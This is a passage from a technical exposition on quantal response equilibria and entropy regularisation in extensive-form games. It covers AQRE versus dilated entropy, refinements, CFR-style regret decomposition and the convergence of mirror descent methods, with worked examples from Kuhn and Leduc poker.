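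Because Player 2 might mistakenly pass at the end, passing becomes the better choice at all three earlier moves. In a game of perfect information, each step of this backward calculation has one answer, so there is exactly one AQRE at each temperature. With imperfect information, the probabilities of the positions within an information set depend on earlier behaviour, so we have to solve for the players' strategies together instead of in one backward pass.

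### Later randomness

The agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) values each action by its expected payoff, whereas dilated entropy uses soft values, which also include the entropy reward from later decisions. In the stop-or-continue tree, all three outcomes pay 1, so stopping and continuing have the same expected payoff. A player therefore stops with probability 1/2 in the AQRE, compared with 1/3 under dilated entropy.

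A logit response over full plans also gives 1/2, because "stop" appears twice in the full normal form. But this agreement depends on the payoffs being equal. If stopping still has a payoff of 1, but left now has a payoff of 2 and right has a payoff of 0, then at τ = 1 the player picks left with probability 0.881 at the second decision.

| Rule | Value given to continuing | Probability of stopping |
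|---|---|---|
| AQRE | 1.762, the expected payoff | 0.318 |
| Logit over reduced plans (dilated entropy) | log(e² + 1) = 2.127 | 0.245 |
| Logit over full plans | log((e² + 1)/2) = 1.434 | 0.393 |

The soft value of 2.127 is the sum of the expected payoff, 1.762, and the entropy of the second choice, 0.365. The two copies of "stop" in the full normal form have the same effect as subtracting log 2 from the soft value. Sokota and colleagues first construct the normal form from all deterministic policies, which are full plans, but then switch to the reduced normal form. The theorem about dilated entropy applies to the reduced form.

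The AQRE also violates the invariance principle, which holds that two games with the same reduced normal form should have the same solution. If a player chooses directly among "stop", "left" and "right", each paying 1, the AQRE gives each probability 1/3. If the player instead chooses between "stop" and "continue", and then between "left" and "right" after continuing, the probabilities become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although the player's plans and payoffs have not changed. The reduced-normal-form QRE gives 1/3 to each in both versions. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* treats the violation as a prediction to test, since people may also respond to how a choice is presented.

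### Decisions that players rarely reach

Suppose that a player chooses between two options whose payoffs differ by 2, but the game reaches this decision only one time in ten because of chance or the opponents' moves. Take τ = 0.5. The AQRE uses the whole difference, so the odds in favour of the better option are

exp(2/0.5) = exp(4), or about 55 to 1.

Dilated entropy multiplies the payoff difference by 0.1 but leaves the entropy reward unchanged. The odds are then

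exp(0.1 × 2/0.5) = exp(0.4), or about 1.5 to 1.

The player's effective temperature is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The probabilities of the player's own earlier moves don't change this temperature, because they multiply the payoff and the entropy reward equally.

To state the general rule, let ρ(I) be the reach of information set I, meaning the probability that chance and the opponents do their part in leading there. Let D(I, a) be the dilated entropy of the player's own decisions after move a. The soft-value recursion then amounts to

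p_I(a) ∝ exp(ρ(I)u(I, a)/τ + D(I, a)).

Removing ρ(I) and D(I, a) leaves the AQRE rule.

Whether reach should matter depends on when we assume the player makes mistakes. Suppose the one-in-ten event is a lottery draw. A player who chooses before the draw compares expected payoffs that differ by only 0.2, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in either model. If the player instead chooses after seeing a successful draw, the AQRE odds rise to 55 to 1, but the reduced-normal-form QRE odds stay at 1.5 to 1 because the reduced normal form is the same in both cases. The reduced-normal-form QRE therefore describes a player who plans the whole game in advance and takes less care over unlikely contingencies, while the AQRE describes one who thinks about a decision only on reaching it.

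Changing the temperature cannot generally turn one model into the other. In Kuhn poker at τ = 0.1, against the fixed opponent from the earlier calculation, Player 1 holding the Jack folds to a raise with probability 0.84 under dilated entropy. Folding is one dollar better than calling, so at the same temperature the AQRE rule gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of folding. This decision has a reach of 1/6, so the AQRE rule reproduces the 0.84 only at τ = 0.6. But the opening decision has a reach of 1/3, so matching its response to payoffs under dilated entropy would require τ = 0.3.

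The entropy reward adds another discrepancy. With a folding probability of 0.84, Player 1 loses an average of 1.08 by checking and 1.00 by raising. Checking loses more because of the occasional mistaken call, so at τ = 0.6 the AQRE rule makes Player 1 check with probability 0.467. With dilated entropy, this probability is 0.543, because the entropy reward for the later choice exceeds the expected loss from mistaken calls.

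### Rewarding entropy only where play goes

Dilated entropy rewards a player's randomness at a decision even if the opponent's moves prevent that decision from arising. A third approach rewards entropy only at the positions that play actually visits. For two-player zero-sum games, Sokota and colleagues call this the MiniMaxEnt objective:

max over Player 1's strategy, min over Player 2's strategy, of
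E[payoff + τ Σ H(Player 1's choices) − τ Σ H(Player 2's choices)].

The payoff is Player 1's, and the sums run over the decisions made in that play of the game. A decision that arises one time in ten contributes a tenth of its payoff difference and a tenth of its entropy. The reach cancels, so the player favours the better option in the example above by 55 to 1, as in the AQRE. But future entropy still affects earlier choices, as it does with dilated entropy.

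The opponent's future entropy also affects a player's strategy. In the stop-or-continue tree, suppose Player 2 chooses between left and right, and every outcome gives 1 to Player 1 and −1 to Player 2. Continuing gives Player 2 an entropy reward of τ log 2, which the objective subtracts from Player 1's utility, so Player 1 stops with probability 2/3. With dilated entropy the probability is 1/2, because Player 1's choice does not change Player 2's entropy term. The AQRE also gives 1/2.

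*Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (Savas, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of objective in games where both players see the current state and choose simultaneously, and the game then moves to a new state at random. Its motivation is that a less committed strategy may be safer if a player's information about the environment is wrong, for instance because it comes from an out-of-date surveillance mission. The players can put different weights on entropy.

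They solve a game with a fixed number of stages by working backwards. At each state, the players face a table of payoffs that includes the value of the next state. If Player 2 makes a logit response with weight τ₂, Player 1 maximises

τ₁H(p) − τ₂ log Σ_w exp(−R(p, w)/τ₂),

where p is Player 1's mixed strategy and R(p, w) is what Player 1 expects when Player 2 chooses w. This expression is strictly concave, so each state has one optimal pair of strategies. When the two weights are equal, the pair is the ordinary QRE of that table. The continuation values in the table contain future entropy, however, so the complete strategies do not generally form an AQRE. Savas and colleagues also prove that depending only on the current state and stage costs a player nothing, even if strategies may depend on the whole history.

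The objective also has a unique solution in finite two-player zero-sum games with hidden information and perfect recall. In sequence form, Player 1's entropy term is concave in Player 1's strategy and linear in Player 2's, and the reverse holds for Player 2's entropy. The objective is therefore concave in Player 1's strategy and convex in Player 2's. At a solution, every available move has positive probability, so play can reach every information set and each player has only one best response. If there were two solutions, each player's strategy from one would also be a best response to the opponent's strategy from the other, so the two solutions must be the same.

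The AQRE does not come from a single objective of this kind. Each agent maximises its expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of its own choice, and ignores the entropy of later choices. The uniqueness proof for dilated entropy also fails for the AQRE, because the two players' payoff terms no longer cancel once each agent divides by the probability of reaching its own information set.

In the table, E(I, a) is the expected entropy of the player's choices after move a at I, minus the expected entropy of the opponent's choices after that move. The payoff u(I, a) is always conditional on reaching I.

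| | Reduced-normal-form QRE | AQRE | Entropy at visited positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | xᵀAy + τD₁(x) − τD₂(y) | At each I: expected payoff + τH(p_I) | E[payoff + τ × own entropy − τ × opponent's entropy] |
| Probability of a at I is proportional to | exp(ρ(I)u(I, a)/τ + D(I, a)) | exp(u(I, a)/τ) | exp(u(I, a)/τ + E(I, a)) |
| Defined by one min-max problem? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unique for each τ > 0 in two-player zero-sum games? | Yes | Yes with perfect information; no general proof otherwise | Yes |
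| Probability of stopping, same player chooses next | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Probability of stopping, opponent chooses next | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Odds for the better option at a decision with reach 0.1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 | 55 to 1 |

### What happens as the temperature goes to zero

At low temperatures, all three kinds of equilibrium approach Nash equilibria, but they can approach different ones. A Nash equilibrium barely restricts behaviour at decisions that play never reaches, since a bad choice there does not change anyone's expected payoff. Refinements, which are stricter definitions of equilibrium, rule out some of these choices.

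A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs about which position the player is at in each information set. Given these beliefs, every player must choose optimally from every information set onwards, including those that the equilibrium never reaches. The beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that they are the limit of beliefs calculated by Bayes' rule from strategies in which every move has positive probability.

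AQREs at falling temperatures provide such a sequence of strategies. Every move has positive probability when the temperature τ is above zero, so Bayes' rule applies everywhere. If one move is worse than another by a gap that doesn't vanish, the odds against it, exp(gap/τ), grow without limit as τ falls to zero. In *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria* (2010), Theodore Turocy uses the fact that the limit of any convergent sequence of AQREs is a sequential equilibrium. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* states that the logit AQRE selects one sequential equilibrium in almost all games.

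The same reasoning applies when entropy counts only at visited positions, because the extra term E(I, a) stays bounded while the payoff term grows. The reasoning fails for dilated entropy if a decision's reach probability shrinks faster than the temperature.

A two-move zero-sum game shows the failure. Player 2 can end the game with no payment, or let Player 1 choose between taking a dollar from Player 2 and taking nothing. Player 2 should end the game, and Player 1 should take the dollar if offered it. At τ = 0.1, Player 1 takes the dollar with probability 0.99995 in the AQRE. In the reduced-normal-form QRE, Player 2 makes the offer with probability about 0.006, and Player 1 takes the dollar with probability 0.51. As τ falls further, Player 1's probability of taking the dollar approaches 1/2, because the probability of Player 2's mistaken offer shrinks faster than τ and Player 1 has almost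 no reason to prepare for it.

The limit is a Nash equilibrium of this game with zero exploitability, but it fails to take advantage of half of the opponent's mistakes. Solving the sequence form by linear programming can also produce such strategies. Miltersen and Sørensen discuss this problem in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* and modify the linear programs so that the solution is a sequential equilibrium.

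Player 1's behaviour in the limit also fails normal-form perfection, which requires a player's complete plans to remain optimal against some sequence of ever smaller mistakes in which the others play every plan with positive probability. If Player 2 makes the offer with any positive probability, "take the dollar" is strictly better than "take nothing". Perfection therefore requires "take nothing" to have probability zero, but its probability in the limit is 1/2.

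The modified QRE with forced mistakes, which Cao and colleagues developed and Hou and colleagues carried over to the sequence form, avoids this because the mistakes disappear more slowly than the temperature. A number t runs from 1 to 0, and the forced mistakes shrink in proportion to t, while the temperature is

τ = 1/(exp(1/t − 1) − 1).

For example, suppose that forced mistakes make up 10% of behaviour at t = 1, divided equally between a player's two options. At t = 0.1 they make up 1%, so Player 2 offers the dollar with probability at least 0.005. The temperature has fallen to about 0.00012, and the odds that Player 1 takes the dollar are now more than exp(40) to 1.

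AQRE limits can also fail to be normal-form perfect. Pimienta and Shen (2010) retell an example by Eric van Damme in which Player 1 chooses who will make the next decision. Whoever decides then picks between an outcome that gives each player a payoff of 1 and one that gives each 0. Player 1 can guarantee a payoff of 1 by keeping the decision and choosing correctly, while handing it over risks a mistake by Player 2. But in the AQRE, Player 1's later agent is as likely to make a mistake as Player 2, so the two options are equally good and Player 1 hands over the decision half of the time at every temperature. In the limit neither player makes a mistake at the second decision, so the limit is a sequential equilibrium. It is not normal-form perfect, because keeping the decision and choosing correctly is a strictly better plan whenever Player 2 might make a mistake.

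### Telling which equilibrium a paper means

The formulas are a better guide than the name, because authors often write "QRE" or "entropy-regularised equilibrium" without explanation. Dilated entropy with equal weights, or a logit response over reduced plans, indicates the reduced-normal-form QRE. Ling and colleagues use "QRE" in this sense and note in their 2018 paper that it differs slightly from the more traditional definition for extensive-form games. Economists studying behaviour in sequential games usually mean the AQRE, as Goeree and colleagues do.

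In reinforcement learning, the payoff estimates inside the logit rule are usually called Q-values, and it matters whether they include future entropy. Classical methods such as SARSA can choose moves by a logit rule over Q-values that count only rewards, which corresponds to the AQRE. Soft Q-learning adds entropy to the rewards, which corresponds to entropy at visited positions. It also matters whether the values are conditional on reaching the decision. Many game-solving algorithms use "counterfactual" values, which include the probability that chance and the opponents lead there. If a logit rule uses these values directly at a fixed temperature, the player chooses more randomly at decisions where that probability is low.

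A recent algorithm for board games such as Go, Hex and Othello shows how to apply this test. In Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, the new policy is

p_new(a) ∝ exp((Q(a) + β log p(a))/(τ + β)),

where p is the current policy and β penalises large changes to it. When the policy stops changing, p_new = p, and β drops out of the equation to leave p(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/τ). The Q-values count only wins, losses and draws, with no reward for later entropy. Although Ota and colleagues describe the result as an entropy-regularised optimal policy, its equation is that of the AQRE.

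## Can the regularised game be solved by learning at each decision point separately?

The regularised game can be solved this way if it has two players and is zero-sum. Each information set gets its own learning algorithm, which sets the probabilities of the moves there and then receives the value of each move. If all the algorithms have low regret, the players' average strategies approach the reduced-normal-form QRE. Farina and colleagues proved this and gave the first algorithm of this kind for computing QREs. Ling and colleagues had used Newton's method, which takes too much computation in large games.

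### From low regret to equilibrium

In the online setting, a player picks a strategy in each round, then sees a loss function and pays its value at that strategy. The player does not know the loss function in advance, and guarantees on regret hold for any sequence of losses, even one that an adversary chooses. In the regularised game, each player's strategy determines the other's loss. If the players choose x_t and y_t in round t, their loss functions are

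Player 1: −xᵀAy_t − τD₁(x)

Player 2: x_tᵀAy − τD₂(y).

Let x̄ and ȳ be the average strategies after T rounds, and let ε₁ and ε₂ be the players' average regrets per round. When we add the two regrets, the payoffs x_tᵀAy_t cancel, which leaves

ε₁ + ε₂ = max_x {xᵀAȳ + τD₁(x)} − min_y {x̄ᵀAy − τD₂(y)} − (τ/T) Σ_t [D₁(x_t) + D₂(y_t)].

The regularised gap of (x̄, ȳ) has the same first two terms, but its last term is −τ[D₁(x̄) + D₂(ȳ)]. Dilated entropy is concave, so the entropy of the average strategy is at least the average of the entropies. The regularised gap is therefore at most ε₁ + ε₂.

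A small gap also means that the average strategies are close to the QRE (x*, y*). In a single decision, a player who chooses p instead of the logit response p* loses τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from p*. In a tree, the loss is τK(x, x*), where K(x, x*) adds up these divergences over the player's information sets, each weighted by x(σ_I). The regularised gap is therefore at least

τ[K(x̄, x*) + K(ȳ, y*)].

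At a lower temperature, the players need a smaller gap to be sure of the same closeness to the QRE.

### Splitting the regret between decisions

The theorem about averages concerns each player's regret over the whole tree. To divide this regret among the information sets, let r_t(I, a) be the payoff r(I, a) from the soft-value recursion, calculated against y_t. The value of the player's current strategy from I onwards is

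W_t(I) = Σ_a p_{t,I}(a)[r_t(I, a) + Σ_J W_t(J)] + τH(p_{t,I}),

with the sum over J as in that recursion. This resembles the soft value, but it uses the player's current probabilities instead of the best ones. The local loss from choosing probabilities p at I is

L_{t,I}(p) = −Σ_a p(a)[r_t(I, a) + Σ_J W_t(J)] − τH(p).

It contains the entropy of the choice at I, while later decisions enter only through the fixed numbers W_t(J).

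We can compare the current strategy with an alternative by changing one decision at a time, starting at the top of the tree. For example, suppose Player 1 holds the Jack in Kuhn poker, with τ = 0.1 and the same fixed opponent as in the earlier calculation. Player 1 currently makes both decisions by tossing a fair coin. The alternative is the best response, which checks with probability 0.543 and folds to a raise with probability 0.841.

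- Changing only the opening move lowers Player 1's utility by 0.001. While Player 1 still calls half of the time after a check, checking is slightly worse than raising.
- Changing the reply as well improves the result at that decision by 0.0313. Player 1 now checks with probability 0.543, so this adds 0.0170 to the total.

The net gain is 0.0160, which is exactly the difference in utility between the two complete strategies. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2022), in *The Power of Regularization in Solving Extensive-Form Games*, state the general version as an equality. For any fixed strategy x with move probabilities p_I,

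regret against x = Σ_I x(σ_I) Σ_t [L_{t,I}(p_{t,I}) − L_{t,I}(p_I)].

The local regret R_I is the largest value that the inner sum can take for any choice of p_I. It follows that

total regret ≤ max_x Σ_I x(σ_I)R_I.

Farina and colleagues call this result the laminar regret decomposition. The weights x(σ_I) never exceed 1, so if every local regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the total regret does too. In the Jack example, the bound for this one round is 0.032, twice the true regret, because it combines the best local improvement at each decision with a strategy that always checks.

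The local algorithms do not need to coordinate. The value of checking keeps changing while the reply does, but the algorithm at the opening move has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of losses.

### One round of the algorithm

Both players carry out the same steps in each round:

1. The algorithm at each information set supplies its current probabilities p_{t,I}.
2. The player multiplies these probabilities down the tree to get the sequence-form strategy x_t, and adds x_t to a running total.
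3. The player uses the opponent's strategy y_t to calculate r_t(I, a) for every move.
4. Starting with the last decisions and working upwards, the player calculates the values W_t(I). These must use the probabilities from step 1, before any algorithm updates them.
5. Each local algorithm receives its loss L_{t,I} and chooses probabilities for the next round. With online gradient descent, for example, it takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the result is not a valid set of probabilities, it moves to the nearest one that is.

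After T rounds, dividing the running total by T gives the average strategy in sequence form. Dividing each branch by the value one step up then gives the average behaviour at I:

Σ_t x_t(σ_I)p_{t,I}(a) / Σ_t x_t(σ_I).

A round in which the player's own moves rarely led to I therefore counts for little in the average at I.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

At τ = 0, the local loss is linear and W_t(J) is the counterfactual value of J, which is the expected payoff from J onwards multiplied by the reach of J. The algorithm is then counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. Its average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. *Regret Matching+* (2023) divides regret in the same way to extend convergence results from normal-form games to trees.

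CFR usually chooses probabilities by regret matching. For each move, it adds up how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that move, and makes the probabilities proportional to the positive totals. If three moves have totals of 3, 1 and −2, their probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 0. Regret matching works with linear losses, but the regularised game has curved ones, so it needs a local algorithm that can handle them, such as gradient descent.

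CFR+ is a faster variant of CFR that resets negative totals to zero, gives later rounds more weight in the average, and has the players update in turn, so that Player 2 responds to Player 1's newest strategy. In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues used it to solve heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker, almost exactly.

Farina and colleagues found a gap in the original proof that CFR+ converges. The proof relies on the theorem about averages, which need not hold when players take turns updating their strategies. In their counterexample, one player picks x to minimise xy and the other picks y to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. If x alternates between 1 and 0 while y alternates between 0 and 1, both players can have zero regret under alternating updates. But their averages are both 1/2, and the minimising player would do better by choosing 0. Neil Burch, Matej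 Moravčík and Martin Schmid repaired the proof in 2019.

### Why entropy speeds up learning

With linear losses, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. To see why, suppose a fair coin decides in each round which of two moves earns 1 and which earns 0. Any learner earns T/2 on average over T rounds. But by chance one move wins more often, and always choosing that move would have earned about 0.4√T more, which is a regret of about 40 after 10,000 rounds.

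An entropy reward makes this lucky streak less valuable in hindsight. The moves' average payoffs differ by only about 1/√T, so the best fixed choice with the entropy reward is close to 50–50. For large T, its expected total advantage over an exact 50–50 choice is about 1/(8τ), or 1.25 at τ = 0.1, and doesn't grow with T.

The general result depends on strong convexity. A loss is α-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as much as (α/2)‖p‖² everywhere. The second derivative of τp log p is τ/p, which is at least τ because p is at most 1, so the entropy term makes every local loss τ-strongly convex. The values of later decisions add only a linear term, which doesn't change the curvature.

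For α-strongly convex losses with gradients no longer than G, the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that gradient descent with step size 1/(αt) in round t has

regret ≤ G²(1 + log T)/(2α).

The proof follows d_t, the squared distance between the learner's choice in round t and the best fixed choice. Strong convexity and the update rule together imply

2 × (regret in round t) ≤ αt(d_t − d_{t+1}) − αd_t + G²/(αt).

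When we add up the rounds, d_t appears with coefficients αt, −α(t − 1) and −α, which cancel. Only the last terms remain, and they add up to at most G²(1 + log T)/α.

With α = τ, each local regret is of order log T/τ, so the regularised gap of the average strategies is of order log T/(τT), compared with 1/√T for linear losses. After a million rounds, (1 + log T)/T is about 0.000015, while 1/√T is 0.001.

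The factor of 1/τ makes the bound large at low temperatures. If G = 1, the bound (1 + log T)/(2τ) falls below √T after about 1,800 rounds at τ = 0.1, but only after about 500,000 rounds at τ = 0.01.

### The gradient at zero probability

The bound requires gradients of limited length, but the gradient of entropy is unbounded. The derivative of τp log p is τ(log p + 1), which goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero. Gradient descent can also produce probabilities of exactly zero when it moves back to the nearest valid probability distribution.

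One solution is to use an algorithm that never gets too close to zero. Follow-the-leader picks the choice that would have had the lowest total loss in all earlier rounds. Write Q_t(a) for r_t(I, a) + Σ_J W_t(J), the value of move a in round t, and Q̄_{t−1}(a) for its average over the earlier rounds. With the entropy term, follow-the-leader's choice is

p_t(a) ∝ exp(Q̄_{t−1}(a)/τ),

which is the logit response to the average values so far. At this point τ log p_t(a) equals Q̄_{t−1}(a) plus a constant, so the slope of the new loss in the direction of a is

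Q̄_{t−1}(a) − Q_t(a) + constant.

The constant has no effect because the probabilities always add up to one, and the logarithm has disappeared. If the values of two moves at I never differ by more than B, we can take G = B. *A Survey of Algorithms and Analysis for Adaptive Online Learning* (2014) proves the logarithmic bound for follow-the-leader with any way of measuring distance. Here, the local regret is at most B²(1 + log T)/(2τ). Unlike gradient descent, follow-the-leader needs no step size, so it does not require knowing how curved the losses are, as the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) points out.

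Gradient descent can instead use a minimum probability γ for every move. A logit response over *n* moves whose values differ by at most B gives each move a probability of at least exp(−B/τ)/n. If γ is no larger than this bound, every best response still meets the minimum, so the QRE and the regularised gap stay the same. If γ equals the bound, each component of the gradient is at most about 2B + τ log *n*, again ignoring constants. For two moves with B = 1 and τ = 0.1, γ would be about 0.00002.

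A larger minimum can change the equilibrium. Liu and colleagues study such games because forced mistakes help find refinements of Nash equilibrium. They prove that the average strategies of a version of CFR with a quadratic term in place of entropy approach the regularised equilibrium. The rate is 1/T with any positive minimum if the weight on the quadratic term is small enough, and T^(−3/4) without a minimum.

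### Experiments on two card games

Farina and colleagues tested the method on Leduc poker and four-card Goofspiel. Their version of Leduc poker has ten cards, two of each of five ranks. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives a private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns over a shared card, and a second round follows with bets twice as large. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. In four-card Goofspiel, each player has cards numbered 1 to 4 and bids one of them for each of four prizes, which appear in random order.

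Farina and colleagues ran gradient descent at every information set with τ = 1 and compared it with CFR+. In Goofspiel, the regularised gap of gradient descent shrank much faster than the exploitability of CFR+. In Leduc poker, the two fell at similar rates at first, but the regularised gap eventually fell faster. CFR+ can handle very large poker games, so they concluded that their method probably can too.

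The comparison is rough because the CFR+ curve measures distance to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, while the gradient descent curve measures distance to a QRE, which can be highly exploitable even when its regularised gap is zero. The temperature is also high for these stakes. In Leduc poker, Player 1's first decision with a particular rank has a reach of 1/5. If one move there is a chip better than another, the odds in its favour are exp(0.2), or about 55 to 45, before counting the entropy of later decisions. The QRE is therefore very random, and the starting strategies may already be fairly close to it.

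Farina and colleagues also counted rounds instead of running time, and the players took turns updating only in CFR+. The results suggest that computing a QRE at this temperature takes about as many rounds as computing a Nash equilibrium, or fewer, but they don't show that adding entropy is a faster way to reach low exploitability.

A second experiment used a quadratic penalty α‖p‖² at each information set instead of entropy. In Leduc poker, the method reached a small regularised gap in far fewer rounds than CFR+ needed to reach comparable exploitability, except when α was very small. An intermediate α worked best because a larger penalty adds curvature but also increases the losses. The quadratic penalty has bounded gradients, so the logarithmic bound applies directly, but its equilibrium is not a logit QRE and can give some moves zero probability.

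### Dilated entropy inside the learning algorithm

So far, dilated entropy has been part of the players' utilities. Online mirror descent instead uses it to measure steps, and so can work with ordinary payoffs. Player 1's next strategy is then the x that maximises

η xᵀAy_t − K(x, x_t),

where η is the step size and K is the weighted divergence from the theorem about averages. There is no entropy in the payoffs, so the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

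| | Ordinary payoffs | Payoffs plus τ × dilated entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate algorithm at each information set | CFR and CFR+: Nash equilibrium | Gradient descent or follow-the-leader on the local losses: QRE |
| Mirror descent with dilated entropy | Multiplicative weights over plans: Nash equilibrium | Regularised mirror descent: QRE |

Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2019), in *Optimistic Regret Minimization for Extensive-Form Games via Dilated Distance-Generating Functions*, show that this update also splits into a separate calculation at each information set. Working upwards from the last decisions, the player calculates

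S(I) = log Σ_a p_{t,I}(a) exp(η r_t(I, a) + Σ_J S(J)),

and the new probability of a at I is proportional to its term in the sum. CFR instead passes the value of the current strategy up the tree. Here S(J) already takes into account how the player is about to improve the later decisions.

If the first strategy is the one with the highest dilated entropy, this is multiplicative weights over all reduced plans, by the equivalence proved in *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent*. Each plan's weight after t rounds is exp(ηt × its payoff against the opponent's average strategy), so the player makes a logit response over reduced plans to that average. The temperature of this response is 1/(ηt), which falls as t grows, whereas the temperature τ in the regularised game is fixed.

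*Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* derived the same updates in a different way. Its method finds the probability of a sequence by calculating the total weight of all plans and the total weight of the plans that leave that sequence out. Repeating this calculation for every sequence would take quadratic time, but sharing the intermediate results reduces it to one pass up the tree and one pass down.

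Mirror descent with dilated entropy has a simple guarantee. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player has N reduced plans, Fan and colleagues show that

regret ≤ (log N)/η + ηT/2.

The first part reflects how far the best strategy might be from the starting point, and the second reflects the regret added by large steps. The best step size is √(2 log N/T), which gives a regret of at most √(2T log N). For Player 1 in Kuhn poker, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 0.026 on this scale.

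Their result that no other function does much better than dilated entropy follows from a broader one, that no algorithm can improve this guarantee by more than logarithmic factors. The proof extends the coin-tossing example to a whole tree. The payoffs are random at every decision, so past rounds don't help predict future ones, but the best strategy in hindsight benefits from luck in many parts of the tree at once.

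The standard guarantee for CFR is proportional to M, the largest number of move sequences that a single plan can include. Multiplicative weights over plans has a guarantee proportional to √M, so if M is 10,000, its factor is 100 times smaller. But these are worst-case guarantees, and variants of CFR are usually faster in practice. In their work on mirror descent, Farina and colleagues also tested "optimistic" algorithms, which use the last loss to predict the next one. These algorithms were faster than CFR+ in a small normal-form game and did well in Kuhn poker, but CFR+ found equilibria faster in games with deeper trees.

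An algorithm can also use dilated entropy both in the utilities, where it sets the target, and in the update, where it controls the steps. Liu and colleagues analyse an optimistic algorithm that does this. Its current strategies converge to the regularised equilibrium at a linear rate, without averaging.

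## When do the players' current strategies converge, and how fast?

With entropy rewards, the players' current strategies in a two-player zero-sum game can converge to the QRE at a linear rate, without averaging. In game trees with hidden information, the strongest proof applies to sequence-form strategies and the reduced-normal-form QRE. The number of steps needed grows as the temperature falls, much more for some algorithms than for others.

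The current strategy matters most when a neural network represents it, because averaging two networks' weights does not average their strategies. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) describes two workarounds. One is to store many old copies of the network and pick one at random for each game, which takes a lot of memory. The other is to train a second network to imitate the average strategy, which introduces additional errors.

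### Why gradient play goes in circles

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. Player 1 wins a dollar from Player 2 if the sides match and loses a dollar to Player 2 if they differ. Let x be the probability that Player 1 shows heads minus the probability that Player 1 shows tails, and define y in the same way for Player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is then xy, and the Nash equilibrium is x = y = 0.

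Suppose that both players keep moving in the direction that raises their own payoff fastest, with step size η:

x′ = x + ηy,  y′ = y − ηx.

If Player 1 favours heads, Player 2 drifts towards tails. Player 1 follows, Player 2 drifts back to heads, and the chase never ends. The step (ηy, −ηx) is always at right angles to the line between (x, y) and the equilibrium, so by Pythagoras' theorem

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

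The players therefore spiral outwards. At η = 0.1 their distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 139 steps, until one of them always shows the same side. Smaller steps slow the spiral but cannot reverse it, and with infinitely small steps the players would circle forever. Larger games have the same problem. According to *NashDreamer* (2026), ordinary policy-gradient methods, which improve a strategy by small steps, are often unsound in matrix games and in sequential games with hidden information because the strategies cycle.

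### How entropy pulls the players inwards

Near a 50–50 choice, the entropy of Player 1's strategy is approximately log 2 − x²/2. With entropy rewards, gradient play therefore becomes

x′ = x + η(y − τx),  y′ = y − η(x + τy),

and each step multiplies the squared distance by

(1 − ητ)² + η² = 1 − 2ητ + η²(1 + τ²).

At each step, entropy reduces the squared distance to the equilibrium by a fraction 2ητ, where η is the step size and τ is the temperature, while the players' reactions to each other still increase it by a fraction of about η². The squared distance therefore shrinks if η is less than about 2τ, so a low temperature requires small steps. At τ = 0.1 and η = 0.1, it shrinks by about 1% per step.

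The general version of this inward pull is strong monotonicity. Write z = (x, y) for the two players' strategies, and G(z) for their gradients combined into one vector, with signs such that the players move in the direction −G(z). Then G is strongly monotone if, for some μ > 0 and all strategies z and z′,

⟨G(z) − G(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z′‖².

If z′ is the equilibrium, the inequality means that the players' direction of movement always has a component towards z′ of at least μ times their distance from it.

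Without entropy, the left-hand side is exactly zero in a zero-sum game because the two players' payoff terms cancel, which is the right angle in matching pennies. With entropy, it equals τ(x − x′)ᵀ(log x − log x′) plus the same expression for y. This is the sum used earlier to show that a table has only one QRE. If each player's distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the left-hand side is at least τ times the squared distance, so μ = τ. Sokota and colleagues prove that dilated entropy makes the sequence-form game strongly monotone too.

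### Magnetic mirror descent

Ling and colleagues' first solver for the regularised tree game, in 2018, used Newton's method. It needs few steps, but each step uses second derivatives and solves a system of linear equations with unknowns for every move sequence of both players. Their 2019 primal-dual method is a first-order method, which uses only gradients, so it can handle larger games. But Sokota and colleagues group it with Farina and colleagues' regret-based method as one whose average strategies converge.

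Their own algorithm, magnetic mirror descent, was the first first-order method with a proof of linear convergence to the QRE of an extensive-form game. In each round, Player 1 chooses the strategy x that maximises

xᵀAy_t + τD₁(x) − (1/η)K(x, x_t),

where K is the weighted divergence from the previous section. Player 1 thus weighs the payoff against the opponent's current strategy, the reward for entropy, and a penalty for moving far from x_t. Player 2 makes the corresponding update at the same time. Neither needs to know the other's payoffs or temperature.

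For a game in table form, the solution is

x_{t+1,i} ∝ [x_{t,i} exp(η(Ay_t)_i)]^(1/(1+ητ)).

The update is easiest to understand when a player has two options, chosen with probabilities p and 1 − p. The new log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), are a weighted average of the old log-odds and those of the logit response to the opponent's current strategy, with weights 1/(1 + ητ) and ητ/(1 + ητ). If the strategies stop changing, each player is making a logit response to the other, so they are at the QRE.

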